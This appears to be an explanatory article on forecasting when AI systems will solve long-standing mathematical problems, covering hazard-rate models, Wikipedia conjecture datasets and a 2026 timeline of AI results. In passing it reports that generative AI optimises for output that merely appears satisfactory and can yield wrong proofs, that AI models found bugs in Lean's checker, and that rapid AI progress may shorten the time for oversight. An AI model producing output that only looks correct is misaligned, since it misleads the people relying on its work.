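# Forecasting When AI Will Solve Long-Standing Open Problems in Science

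## What is an open problem, and what does a forecast of its solution say?

An open problem is a precisely stated question that specialists have tried to answer but that has no accepted answer. Mathematicians and scientists keep lists of such questions, some of which have gone unanswered for more than a century. Between late 2025 and December 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved several famous ones, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. Forecasting the next solutions means assigning them probabilities and dates, which requires some knowledge of how mathematicians settle a question and how forecasters state a prediction.

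### Conjectures, proofs and disproofs

Many open problems in mathematics are conjectures, statements that mathematicians have grounds to believe but that nobody has proved. The grounds may be computed examples or a proof of a simpler case. Bernhard Riemann called his own conjecture very probable and put the search for a proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts" (translation quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

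A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted axioms to the statement. It covers every case at once, even when there are infinitely many and no computer could check them one by one. A disproof needs only one case in which the statement fails, called a counterexample. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, one must either prove that the equations always give smooth solutions or find one situation where they don't, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*. Although a single counterexample would be enough to settle it, the question stayed open for about 90 years.

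A problem can also end in a third way, when someone proves that the statement is undecidable, meaning it can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed this for the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

### How a problem becomes famous

Thousands of conjectures are open at any time, and few people outside a specialty have heard of more than a handful. Those few are famous partly because of their age. The Riemann hypothesis was already 41 years old when David Hilbert included it among the 23 problems of his Paris address in 1900. Failed attempts also add to a problem's fame, since each one suggests that the familiar methods are not enough. Amateurs fail too, and Tao (2026) remarks in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that every mathematician with a public email address knows the steady stream of supposed proofs of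 the Riemann hypothesis.

Some problems are famous because of what would follow from an answer. The P versus NP problem is whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and much of modern encryption relies on puzzles that seem hard to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, count bank transactions and nuclear secrets among the things a solution could endanger. A proof that P equals NP would threaten encryption if it supplied a method fast enough to use, but most specialists expect that P and NP differ, and a proof of that would break no code. The practical stakes can also be smaller than a problem's fame suggests. The Navier–Stokes equations are used in weather forecasting and aircraft design, but Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, points out that this use does not depend on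 the answer to the famous open question about them.

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a prize of one million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems. Its advisory board consulted leading experts and, according to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, focused on classic questions that had resisted solution for many years. Because the board selected hard problems, the seven are a poor sample of open problems in general.

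| Problem | In a phrase | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | A closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point is a sphere, up to stretching | Solved: Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | The "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which govern how far the primes stray from their average distribution, all have real part 1/2 | Solved: Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof found with the company's model Claude in November 2026 |
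| Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness | Does a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stay smooth? | Solved: an OpenAI system proved in September 2026 that it can break down |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Does a type of quantum theory used in particle physics have a rigorous construction, and is there a minimum energy above its empty state? | Half solved: OpenAI's AI-generated construction settled existence in October 2026; the mass gap is open |
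| P versus NP | If a solution is easy to check, is it also easy to find? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | For certain cubic equations, counts of solutions in clock arithmetic determine how plentiful the fractional solutions are | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Certain topological features of the solution set of algebraic equations all come from further algebraic equations | Open |

The open entries follow MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, whose table shows their status on 23 November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, reports no further solutions. The institute has so far awarded a prize only for the Poincaré conjecture, and its rules require publication and a wait of at least two years before it considers a claim. The nearest advance on P versus NP came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released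 a proof of an algebraic analogue known as VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs leave P versus NP itself open.

### How an AI system works on a proof

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers then train the model further on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes it more likely to reason in ways that lead to correct answers. Given a conjecture, the model writes out long reasoning in which it states related theorems, tries an approach on a small case, finds that a step fails and starts again. Much of this text doesn't contribute to a solution, but if one approach works, the model turns it into a proof.

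An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can run code or look up a paper, read the result and choose its next step. Many agents can run at once and message each other. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such effort. OpenAI used an internal model (one used in-house but not released). The company's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down.

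Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result to build on. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the answer ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first launch. By then, the work on Navier–Stokes had used 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens.

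People chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the effort, and the agents produced the mathematics. Outsiders could not see any of this work. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, eleven days before the announcement, so a forecaster who judged only by released models had outdated information.

### What Lean checks

A model can write a proof that looks right and is wrong. Tao explains that generative AI optimises for output that appears satisfactory, which makes it good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. Lean has become important because human referees are slow to catch such errors. It is a programming language in which a proof can be written as code, so that a computer checks every step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove software correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes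 and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large library of verified definitions and theorems, which Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives as the main reason for using the language. Until recently people wrote the code by hand, often in teams of volunteers. AI now writes most of the code a new proof needs, and in the Navier–Stokes case OpenAI's released model GPT‑6 Astra translated the proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours.

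In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. During 2026, AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Lean's developers therefore recommend also running a proof through several independently written checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

The formal statement of a theorem is the weaker point. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version in Lean code that looks faithful but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful and reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have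 a valid proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of the Yang–Mills construction was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

So "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked much more thoroughly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day of the release of the 17 million lines of code, volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the right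 one, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. People will take far longer to understand the argument.

### Probabilities, median dates and resolution criteria

At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked Aaronson how long it would take an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, and woke the next day to news of the proof. Neither remark can be scored as a forecast, because "several years" sets no deadline and there is no agreed test for when the hypothesis counts as "proved".

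A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a deadline, for example a 30 percent chance that someone settles the Hodge conjecture before 2030. Such forecasts have to be checked over a long series, since one outcome can hardly show whether a probability was right. About three in ten of the events that a reliable forecaster puts at 30 percent should happen. When the question is a date, forecasters spread their probability across possible dates. The median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It need not be the most likely date, and two forecasters with the same median may give very different probabilities to the years before and after it. For a whole set of problems, a forecaster may instead give a hazard rate (the chance per year that a problem still open is solved) or a half-life (the time until half the set is solved).

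Every such forecast depends on its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, supplies an example in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The event is the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem by AI, and the question attaches these conditions:

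- The AI system operates independently.
- It solves the problem or shows that it is undecidable.
- A peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof or disproof.

The pooled forecast of 17 people had a median of December 2035. They gave the event a 26.5 percent chance of happening before 2030 and a 75 percent chance of happening by August 2045. They gave a 7.3 percent chance that it would happen after the start of 2070 or never.

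In September 2026 OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes. That did not by itself resolve the forecasting question, because the write-up was on the company's website rather than in a journal, and because staff had redirected the agents along the way, so it is arguable whether they worked "independently". The December 2035 forecast is therefore not about the mathematics alone, and may include some years for peer review.

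### Tournaments and markets

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers put the same questions to many people and rank them by accuracy once the answers are known. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Superforecasters are people chosen for unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Most have no special training in the subject of a given question, which matters when the question is about a conjecture that few people can state.

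A prediction market uses money in place of a scoring rule. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if someone settles P versus NP before 2030. If the contract trades at 20 cents, the market's probability is roughly 20 percent. A trader who believes the probability is 30 percent expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The method works less well for distant dates, because a contract that pays out in ten years ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. A price set by a handful of traders may also reflect little more than their enthusiasm.

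People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, follow these dates because problems that experts have failed to solve for decades are a demanding test of what AI can do. Systems that can solve them might also speed up AI research and cause a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast. People would then have less time to improve oversight, their ability to monitor AI systems and correct what they do.

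## How long did open problems last before AI?

Forecasts usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. For open problems, that is how quickly mathematicians solved them without AI. The waiting times varied widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, and the first four on the list had been open for 60, 78, 8 and 24 years.

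Those four waits average a little over 42 years, but the average is a poor guide to how long the next problem will last. A list of proved conjectures leaves out those still open, including the ones that take longest. The Riemann hypothesis was already about a century old in 1960, and any such list made before November 2026 would leave it out.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They handle it with survival analysis, which also works for conjectures, with a proof or disproof taking the place of a death.

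### Hazard rates and half-lives

Suppose each of 100 open problems has a 1 percent chance of being solved in any given year. On average, mathematicians solve one problem in the first year, leaving 99, and 0.99 in the second, leaving 98.01. The number solved each year keeps shrinking because fewer problems are left.

The 1 percent is the hazard rate, written h. If h is constant, the share of problems still open after t years is

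S(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp(−ht) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ht. To find the half-life, one sets S(t) equal to 1/2 and solves for t, which gives ln 2 / h, or roughly 0.693 / h. A hazard rate of 0.01 a year therefore means a half-life of 69 years. The average waiting time is 1 / h, in this case 100 years. It is longer than the half-life because a few problems last for centuries and pull the average up.

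A constant hazard rate also implies that a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved, so a conjecture that has been open for 300 years would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed last month. This is hard to reject as a description of a whole list of problems, though few mathematicians would believe it of any particular pair.

### Counting the problems that are still open

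If a problem has been open for 60 years, we know that its waiting time is more than 60 years, but not how much more. Leaving it out or treating it as solved today would bias the estimate towards short waits. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, includes each open problem for as long as it has been observed and then drops it from the count.

Here is how that works for five invented problems, in order of how long each has been open.

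| Problem | Years open | Outcome | Problems followed for at least this long | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Solved | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 20 | Open today | 4 | 80% |
| C | 40 | Solved | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| D | 60 | Open today | 2 | 53% |
| E | 170 | Solved | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

The estimate drops only when someone solves a problem. At 10 years, one of the five problems is solved, leaving four fifths unsolved. Problem B is only 20 years old, so nobody can know yet whether it will last 40, and it leaves the count without changing the estimate. At 40 years, one of the three remaining problems is solved, which cuts the estimate by a third. The estimate ends at zero because the problem with the longest record happens to be solved, so the zero is weak evidence of how long problems can last.

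If the hazard rate is constant, a quicker way to estimate it is to divide the number of problems solved by the total years all the problems were open. Mathematicians solved three of the five problems, which were open for 300 years in total, so the rate is 3/300 = 0.01 a year and the average wait is 100 years. Averaging only the three solved problems would have given 73 years.

Both methods assume that problems that drop out of the count are as hard as those that stay in. This assumption is reasonable if problem B drops out only because it is young.

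### Two studies of conjectures on Wikipedia

In December 2010, New Scientist published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland of when someone would settle P versus NP. Based on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open, they put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50 percent. Critics objected that the sample contained only solved problems, and that there were now far more mathematicians, with better tools, than in earlier centuries.

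In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried to answer both objections with a larger sample. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and searched for the year each was stated and the year, if any, someone proved or disproved it. They discarded 16 whose dates they could not determine. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144, and 84 were still open.

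The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. This growth makes waiting times look shorter than they are, because most of the conjectures are too recent to have had a long wait, however hard they are. Hisano and Sornette also found too few conjectures with waits of moderate length and concluded that many were missing from the list. They therefore removed all waits shorter than 20 years, which left 42 settled and 80 open conjectures.

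They then simulated the history of mathematics. The program created artificial conjectures in numbers that grew by 2 percent a year and gave each a random waiting time. The researchers adjusted the distribution of these times until the simulated data resembled the real data. They tried four families of distribution. None fitted significantly better than the others, so they kept the simplest, the exponential, with a hazard rate of 0.01 a year.

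One can reproduce that figure by hand. In a model of this kind, the ratio of settled to open problems approaches the hazard rate divided by the growth rate of new conjectures. With 42 settled problems, 80 open ones and growth of 0.02, the hazard rate is 0.02 × 42/80, or about 0.0105. The full sample, with 60 settled problems and 84 open ones, would give a rate of 0.014 and a half-life of 49 years. Dropping the short waits thus lowers the rate by about a quarter.

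Hisano and Sornette wrote that mathematics had changed too much, and that the data were too few, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". They claimed only that they could not reject the 0.01 model. They published a version of the paper in The Mathematical Intelligencer as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

They nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024, which seems too high on their own model. They mention an allowance for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41 percent is exactly what a constant rate of 0.01 gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024. The problem was still open in 2012, 41 years into that period, and the same rate gives only about an 11 percent chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years.

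The second dataset comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The group applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator and fitted an exponential curve to the result. The curve followed the data closely and had a half-life of 117 years. The fit leaves out the last data point, at 750 years, because the estimated share of open problems there was zero and the spreadsheet function used for the fit takes logarithms, which are undefined at zero.

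| | Hisano and Sornette | AI Impacts (Bergal) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | Wikipedia's list of conjectures, status in January 2012 | Conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, status updated in 2020 |
| Method | Simulation matched to waits of 20 years or more | Kaplan–Meier estimate with a fitted exponential curve |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.01 | 0.0059 |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
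| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Share still open after 100 years | 37% | 55% |

### Why the two rates differ

Both samples come from Wikipedia and probably overlap heavily, so the choice of conjectures is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely reason is how the few conjectures that lasted for centuries were treated.

Hisano and Sornette wanted a rate that described most of their sample, and they accepted that about half a dozen settled conjectures did not fit their model well. The AI Impacts curve, by contrast, is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the Kaplan–Meier estimates. An ordinary fit gives a point based on two or three very old conjectures as much weight as one based on a hundred young ones. If the old conjectures lasted unusually long, they flatten the line and lower the rate. At a rate of 0.01 per year, only about one conjecture in 1,800 would last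 750 years, compared with one in 85 at the AI Impacts rate.

Neither study applied its method to the other's list, so this explanation is untested. A sensible forecaster would use both rates and treat the difference between them as the minimum uncertainty.

### Biases in the lists

Wikipedia's editors list conjectures that people remember, and a conjecture settled within a few years seldom becomes famous enough to be listed. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their sample was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle. Both studies therefore probably understate how quickly mathematicians settle conjectures in general. This bias matters less for forecasting the Hodge conjecture, which is famous because it has resisted solution, than for forecasting a typical question at the end of a research paper.

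Memory can also bias the rate upwards. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, since a solved conjecture becomes a named theorem, while an abandoned one may drop out of the literature. Very recent solutions are also easy to remember. Nobody has measured these effects, so their combined direction is unknown.

How long a problem has been open can be hard to measure. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, note that P versus NP can be dated to Cook's statement in 1971 or to a letter Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. They also mention the honeycomb conjecture, that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999, but probably no one was trying to prove it for most of the two thousand years in between.

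The most serious complication is the growth in the number of mathematicians. A rate estimated from several centuries of data mixes periods when a few hundred people worked on such questions with periods when many thousands did. This growth could have made the modern rate much higher than the average, but mathematicians also pose conjectures, and the number of new conjectures grew at roughly the same 2 percent a year as the population. The effort available for each conjecture may therefore have changed little, which would explain why a constant rate fits as well as it does. Hisano and Sornette had no direct count of mathematicians, so they used world population, which they thought probably understated the growth of the profession.

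### Do old problems last longer?

Lipton and Regan show that a constant hazard rate conflicts with most people's intuition that a problem which has survived for 300 years is harder than one which has survived for three. If someone comes across a problem at a random moment in its life, there is a 75 percent chance that at least a quarter of that life remains, in which case the problem will last for at least another third of its present age. An 87-year-old conjecture would then have a 75 percent chance of surviving another 29 years, and a hazard rate of 1 percent a year gives almost the same figure. The two approaches diverge for older conjectures. A 300-year-old conjecture would have a 75 percent chance of lasting another century on the first approach and a 37 percent chance on the second.

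The argument depends on people encountering a problem at a random time, but they usually hear of it once it is old and famous. A better reason to expect the rate to fall with age is that mathematicians tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose that half of a set of conjectures are fairly easy, with a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.5 percent. The average rate starts at 2.75 percent. After 50 years, most of the easy ones have been solved, about nine in ten of those left are hard, and the average rate has dropped to 0.9 percent, even though no problem has become harder.

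Under Laplace's rule of succession, the longer a problem has been open, the less likely it is to be solved in the next year. A problem that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance, which is 4.5 percent for a 20-year-old problem and 0.6 percent for a 160-year-old one. In *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, Sempere (2022) applied the rule to 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, and calculated the chance that each would be solved by 2027 and by 2032. The rule implied with 90 percent confidence that between 11 and 24 would be solved within five years. Constant annual rates of 0.0059 and 0.01 would give about 6 and 10, because they do not give younger conjectures a higher chance. Sempere meant the experiment to test the rule, but the five years run until late 2027 and the result will now include problems that AI solved.

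### What happened to the famous lists

Curated lists offer a partial check, because the problems were chosen before anyone knew which would be solved. Hilbert's list of 1900 has the longest record. Max Dehn solved the third problem, on cutting up solids of equal volume, that same year. Emil Artin solved the seventeenth in 1927, the seventh was solved in 1934 and the nineteenth in 1957. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that the algorithm Hilbert asked for in the tenth problem cannot exist. The list does not give a clean hazard rate, however, because the fourth and twenty-third problems are too vague to solve, and specialists disagree about whether existing results answer several of the others.

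In 1998 Stephen Smale drew up a similar list of 18 problems for the next century. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had fully solved three: the Poincaré conjecture, a question about a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, and one about the average speed of solving polynomial equations. That is three solutions in about 430 problem-years, or 0.007 per problem per year. The figure is rough because some of Smale's problems are loosely worded too.

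The seven Millennium Prize Problems have precise official statements. Between May 2000 and September 2026, when OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes, the only solution was Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. One solution in about 160 problem-years is a rate of 0.006 per problem per year. Both lists give rates near the range from Wikipedia, which is reassuring, but a single solution is compatible with rates several times higher or lower. The prize money had no visible effect on the pace, although one solution is too few to rule one out.

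The mathematician Paul Erdős offered much smaller sums for far more problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017), he attached rewards to hundreds of his own questions, from $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard he thought they were. In 1974 he paid $1,000 to Endre Szemerédi for a solution that was later the main reason Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. After Erdős died in 1996, his friend Ronald Graham managed a fund for the remaining prizes. In 1998 Graham and Fan Chung published a book of about 200 Erdős problems in graph theory, the study of networks, and by 2017 they had paid out for only three of them.

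Three payments over 19 years for 200 problems would be a rate of about 0.0008 per problem per year, far below any of the others. But there may be fewer payments than solutions, since some of Erdős's problems carry no prize. Graham was also strict about what he rewarded. The "happy ending" problem, a question from the 1930s about polygons formed by scattered points, carried a $500 prize. When a new result came very close to the exact conjecture, he praised it but hesitated to reward anything short of a full proof.

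The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website with a larger catalogue of Erdős's questions. On 31 October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025). "Open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. The label did not show that anyone had tried hard to solve the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes many of the listed problems that AI later solved as obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website drew attention to them. A survival rate for such a list would largely measure neglect, because even an easy problem can stay open indefinitely if nobody works on it.

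### Six Millennium problems over five years

At the start of 2026, six of the Millennium problems were open. A forecaster could have used the historical record alone to estimate the chance that at least one would be solved within five years. A problem with a constant annual solution rate h stays open for five years with probability exp(−5h). If the problems are independent, all six stay open with probability (exp(−5h))⁶ = exp(−30h), so the chance that at least one is solved is 1 − exp(−30h).

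| | Rate 0.0059 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One named problem falls within five years | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| At least one of the six falls | 16% | 26% |
| Two or more of the six fall | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The choice between the two datasets changes the answer by ten percentage points. Both figures may be too high, because the calculation treats the six problems as typical of remembered conjectures, but the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them because they had long resisted solution.

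Independence is a doubtful assumption even when people do all the work. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems as a test for AI systems and made sure that no solution would immediately settle another problem on the list. But seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and they say one new insight could conceivably answer all seven. The Millennium problems come from more distant fields, but one AI system can attempt all of them, so a system strong enough to solve one has a better chance at the rest. If problems tend to be solved together, the expected number of solutions stays the same, while the chance of at least one goes down and the chance of several goes up. In the extreme case where either all six were solved or none were, the chance of at least one solution would drop from 26 percent to 5 percent.

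The calculation also assumes a constant pool of solvers, which AI has changed far more than population growth ever did. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were both solved in 2026. If problems were solved independently at the historical rates, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year would be about 1 in 700 at the higher rate and 1 in 1,900 at the lower. A change in the hazard rate is a much more plausible explanation than chance. A tenfold increase would raise the five-year figure from 26 to 95 percent. The Wikipedia data cannot show how large the increase has been, since they end in 2012 and 2020, years before OpenAI's agents attempted Navier–Stokes. They are still useful for estimating what human mathematicians would have achieved without AI.

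## Which long-standing problems has AI solved?

The series of AI results began in January 2026 with an obscure question about factorials, and by 4 December it included work in four-dimensional topology. The best-known results were on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The table lists the main results in order of announcement and measures each problem's age from its first clear statement.

| Problem | Posed | Announced in 2026 | Age in years | System and people | Form of proof |
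|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728, on factorials | 1975 | 4 January | 51 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle; Kevin Barreto and Liam Price chose the problem and wrote the prompts | Lean, then a written version |
| Unit distance conjecture (false) | 1946 | 20 May | 80 | Internal OpenAI model; mathematicians checked and simplified the proof | Written proof |
| Jacobian conjecture (false) | 1939 | 19 July | 87 | Claude Fable 5 with Levent Alpöge | Disproof posted online, then checked by mathematicians |
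| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 1934 | 8 September (found 5 September) | 92 | About 10,000 agents on an internal OpenAI model; staff directed the effort | Written proof and Lean |
| 3SUM hypothesis (false) | 1995 | 5 October | 31 | Internal Anthropic model; two computer scientists strengthened the result | Written paper |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | 26 October (found 18 October) | 35 | OpenAI models | Written proof and Lean |
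| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November (found 16 November) | 167 | Claude with Alpöge, who guided much of the work | Lean only |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 1934 | 20 November | 92 | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI models | Files in a public repository |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 23 November | 47 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, separately | Two proofs |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | 1980s | 2 December | About 40 | Agents on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by Carlo Pagano | Paper with computer-checked main theorems |
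| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (false) | 1956 at the earliest | 4 December | Up to 70 | Internal OpenAI model | Six papers, main result in Lean |

A problem's age was a poor predictor of when AI solved it. AI solved the 92-year-old Navier–Stokes problem four weeks before it resolved the 31-year-old 3SUM hypothesis, and it solved the oldest problem in the middle of the autumn rather than at the end.

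The intervals between the dates in the table are 136, 60, 51, 27, 21, 25, 3, 9 and 2 days. The first four average a little under 70 days and the last five average 12. Part of this acceleration depends on which results the table includes. It leaves out ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August and 377 that the company released on 6 October, so the summer and early autumn look emptier than they were. Companies also choose their release dates, and Alpöge held the Riemann proof back for four days. Still, only a very different selection would make the pace look constant.

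### The Erdős problems in the winter of 2025–26

In October 2025, OpenAI staff credited GPT-5 with solving several of Paul Erdős's problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in print. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company faced criticism for overstating the model's role.

The second false alarm came from Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. In December 2025 they began giving batches of problems from Thomas Bloom's website to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model made little headway when told that a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that presented problems as easier than they were. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets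 of integers, and described it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question himself in 1977.

By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. If a + b = n, then a!b! always divides n!. Erdős and three co-authors asked whether there are infinitely many cases in which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b both a fair fraction of n and a + b larger than n by a multiple of log n. The solution shows that there are. The proof turns the question into one about binomial coefficients and then works prime by prime, using Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century rule for determining divisibility from the carries in an addition.

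GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer who was active on the site, then had ChatGPT write a version for people to read. Barreto and Price chose the problem and wrote the prompts. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He asked a chatbot for a proof, gave it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeated the process until the objections stopped.

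In January, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to solve four of the problems on Bloom's list and find forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a second DeepMind team announced nine solutions by an agent. Barreto and Price were also behind one of the more significant results, on Problem 1196, which asks how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Both are authors of the May paper that resolved the problem, along with Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford.

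Few mathematicians would have called problem 728 important, and its proof uses familiar tools. But unlike in the autumn, a model had supplied the argument itself instead of finding someone else's. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, not from companies using their stronger internal ones. So for a few months, until May, an outsider could follow the state of the art by reading a website.

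### The unit distance conjecture

Among n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives more. In a grid with spacing 1, the distance between two points is √(a² + b²) for whole numbers a and b, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point deep inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n unit distances. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so the multiple of n keeps growing, though more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

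Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. He could prove only that the maximum is at most about n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter later lowered the upper bound to n^(4/3), where it has stayed.

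On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. There is a fixed number ε > 0, and there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with i² = −1. The model replaced them with number fields, which one obtains from the fractions by adding roots of polynomials, and whose size mathematicians measure by a whole number known as the degree. The construction then runs as follows:

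1. Take a number field of high degree and treat its integers, divided by a fixed denominator, as a regular lattice of points in a space with many complex coordinates.
2. Find a large supply of lattice elements whose absolute value is exactly 1 in every coordinate. A counting argument shows that they exist.
3. Keep only the lattice points inside a bounded region. Adding one of the special elements to a point near the middle gives another point in the region.
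4. Project everything onto a single coordinate, which is a copy of the ordinary plane. Each such pair of points now lies exactly one unit apart.

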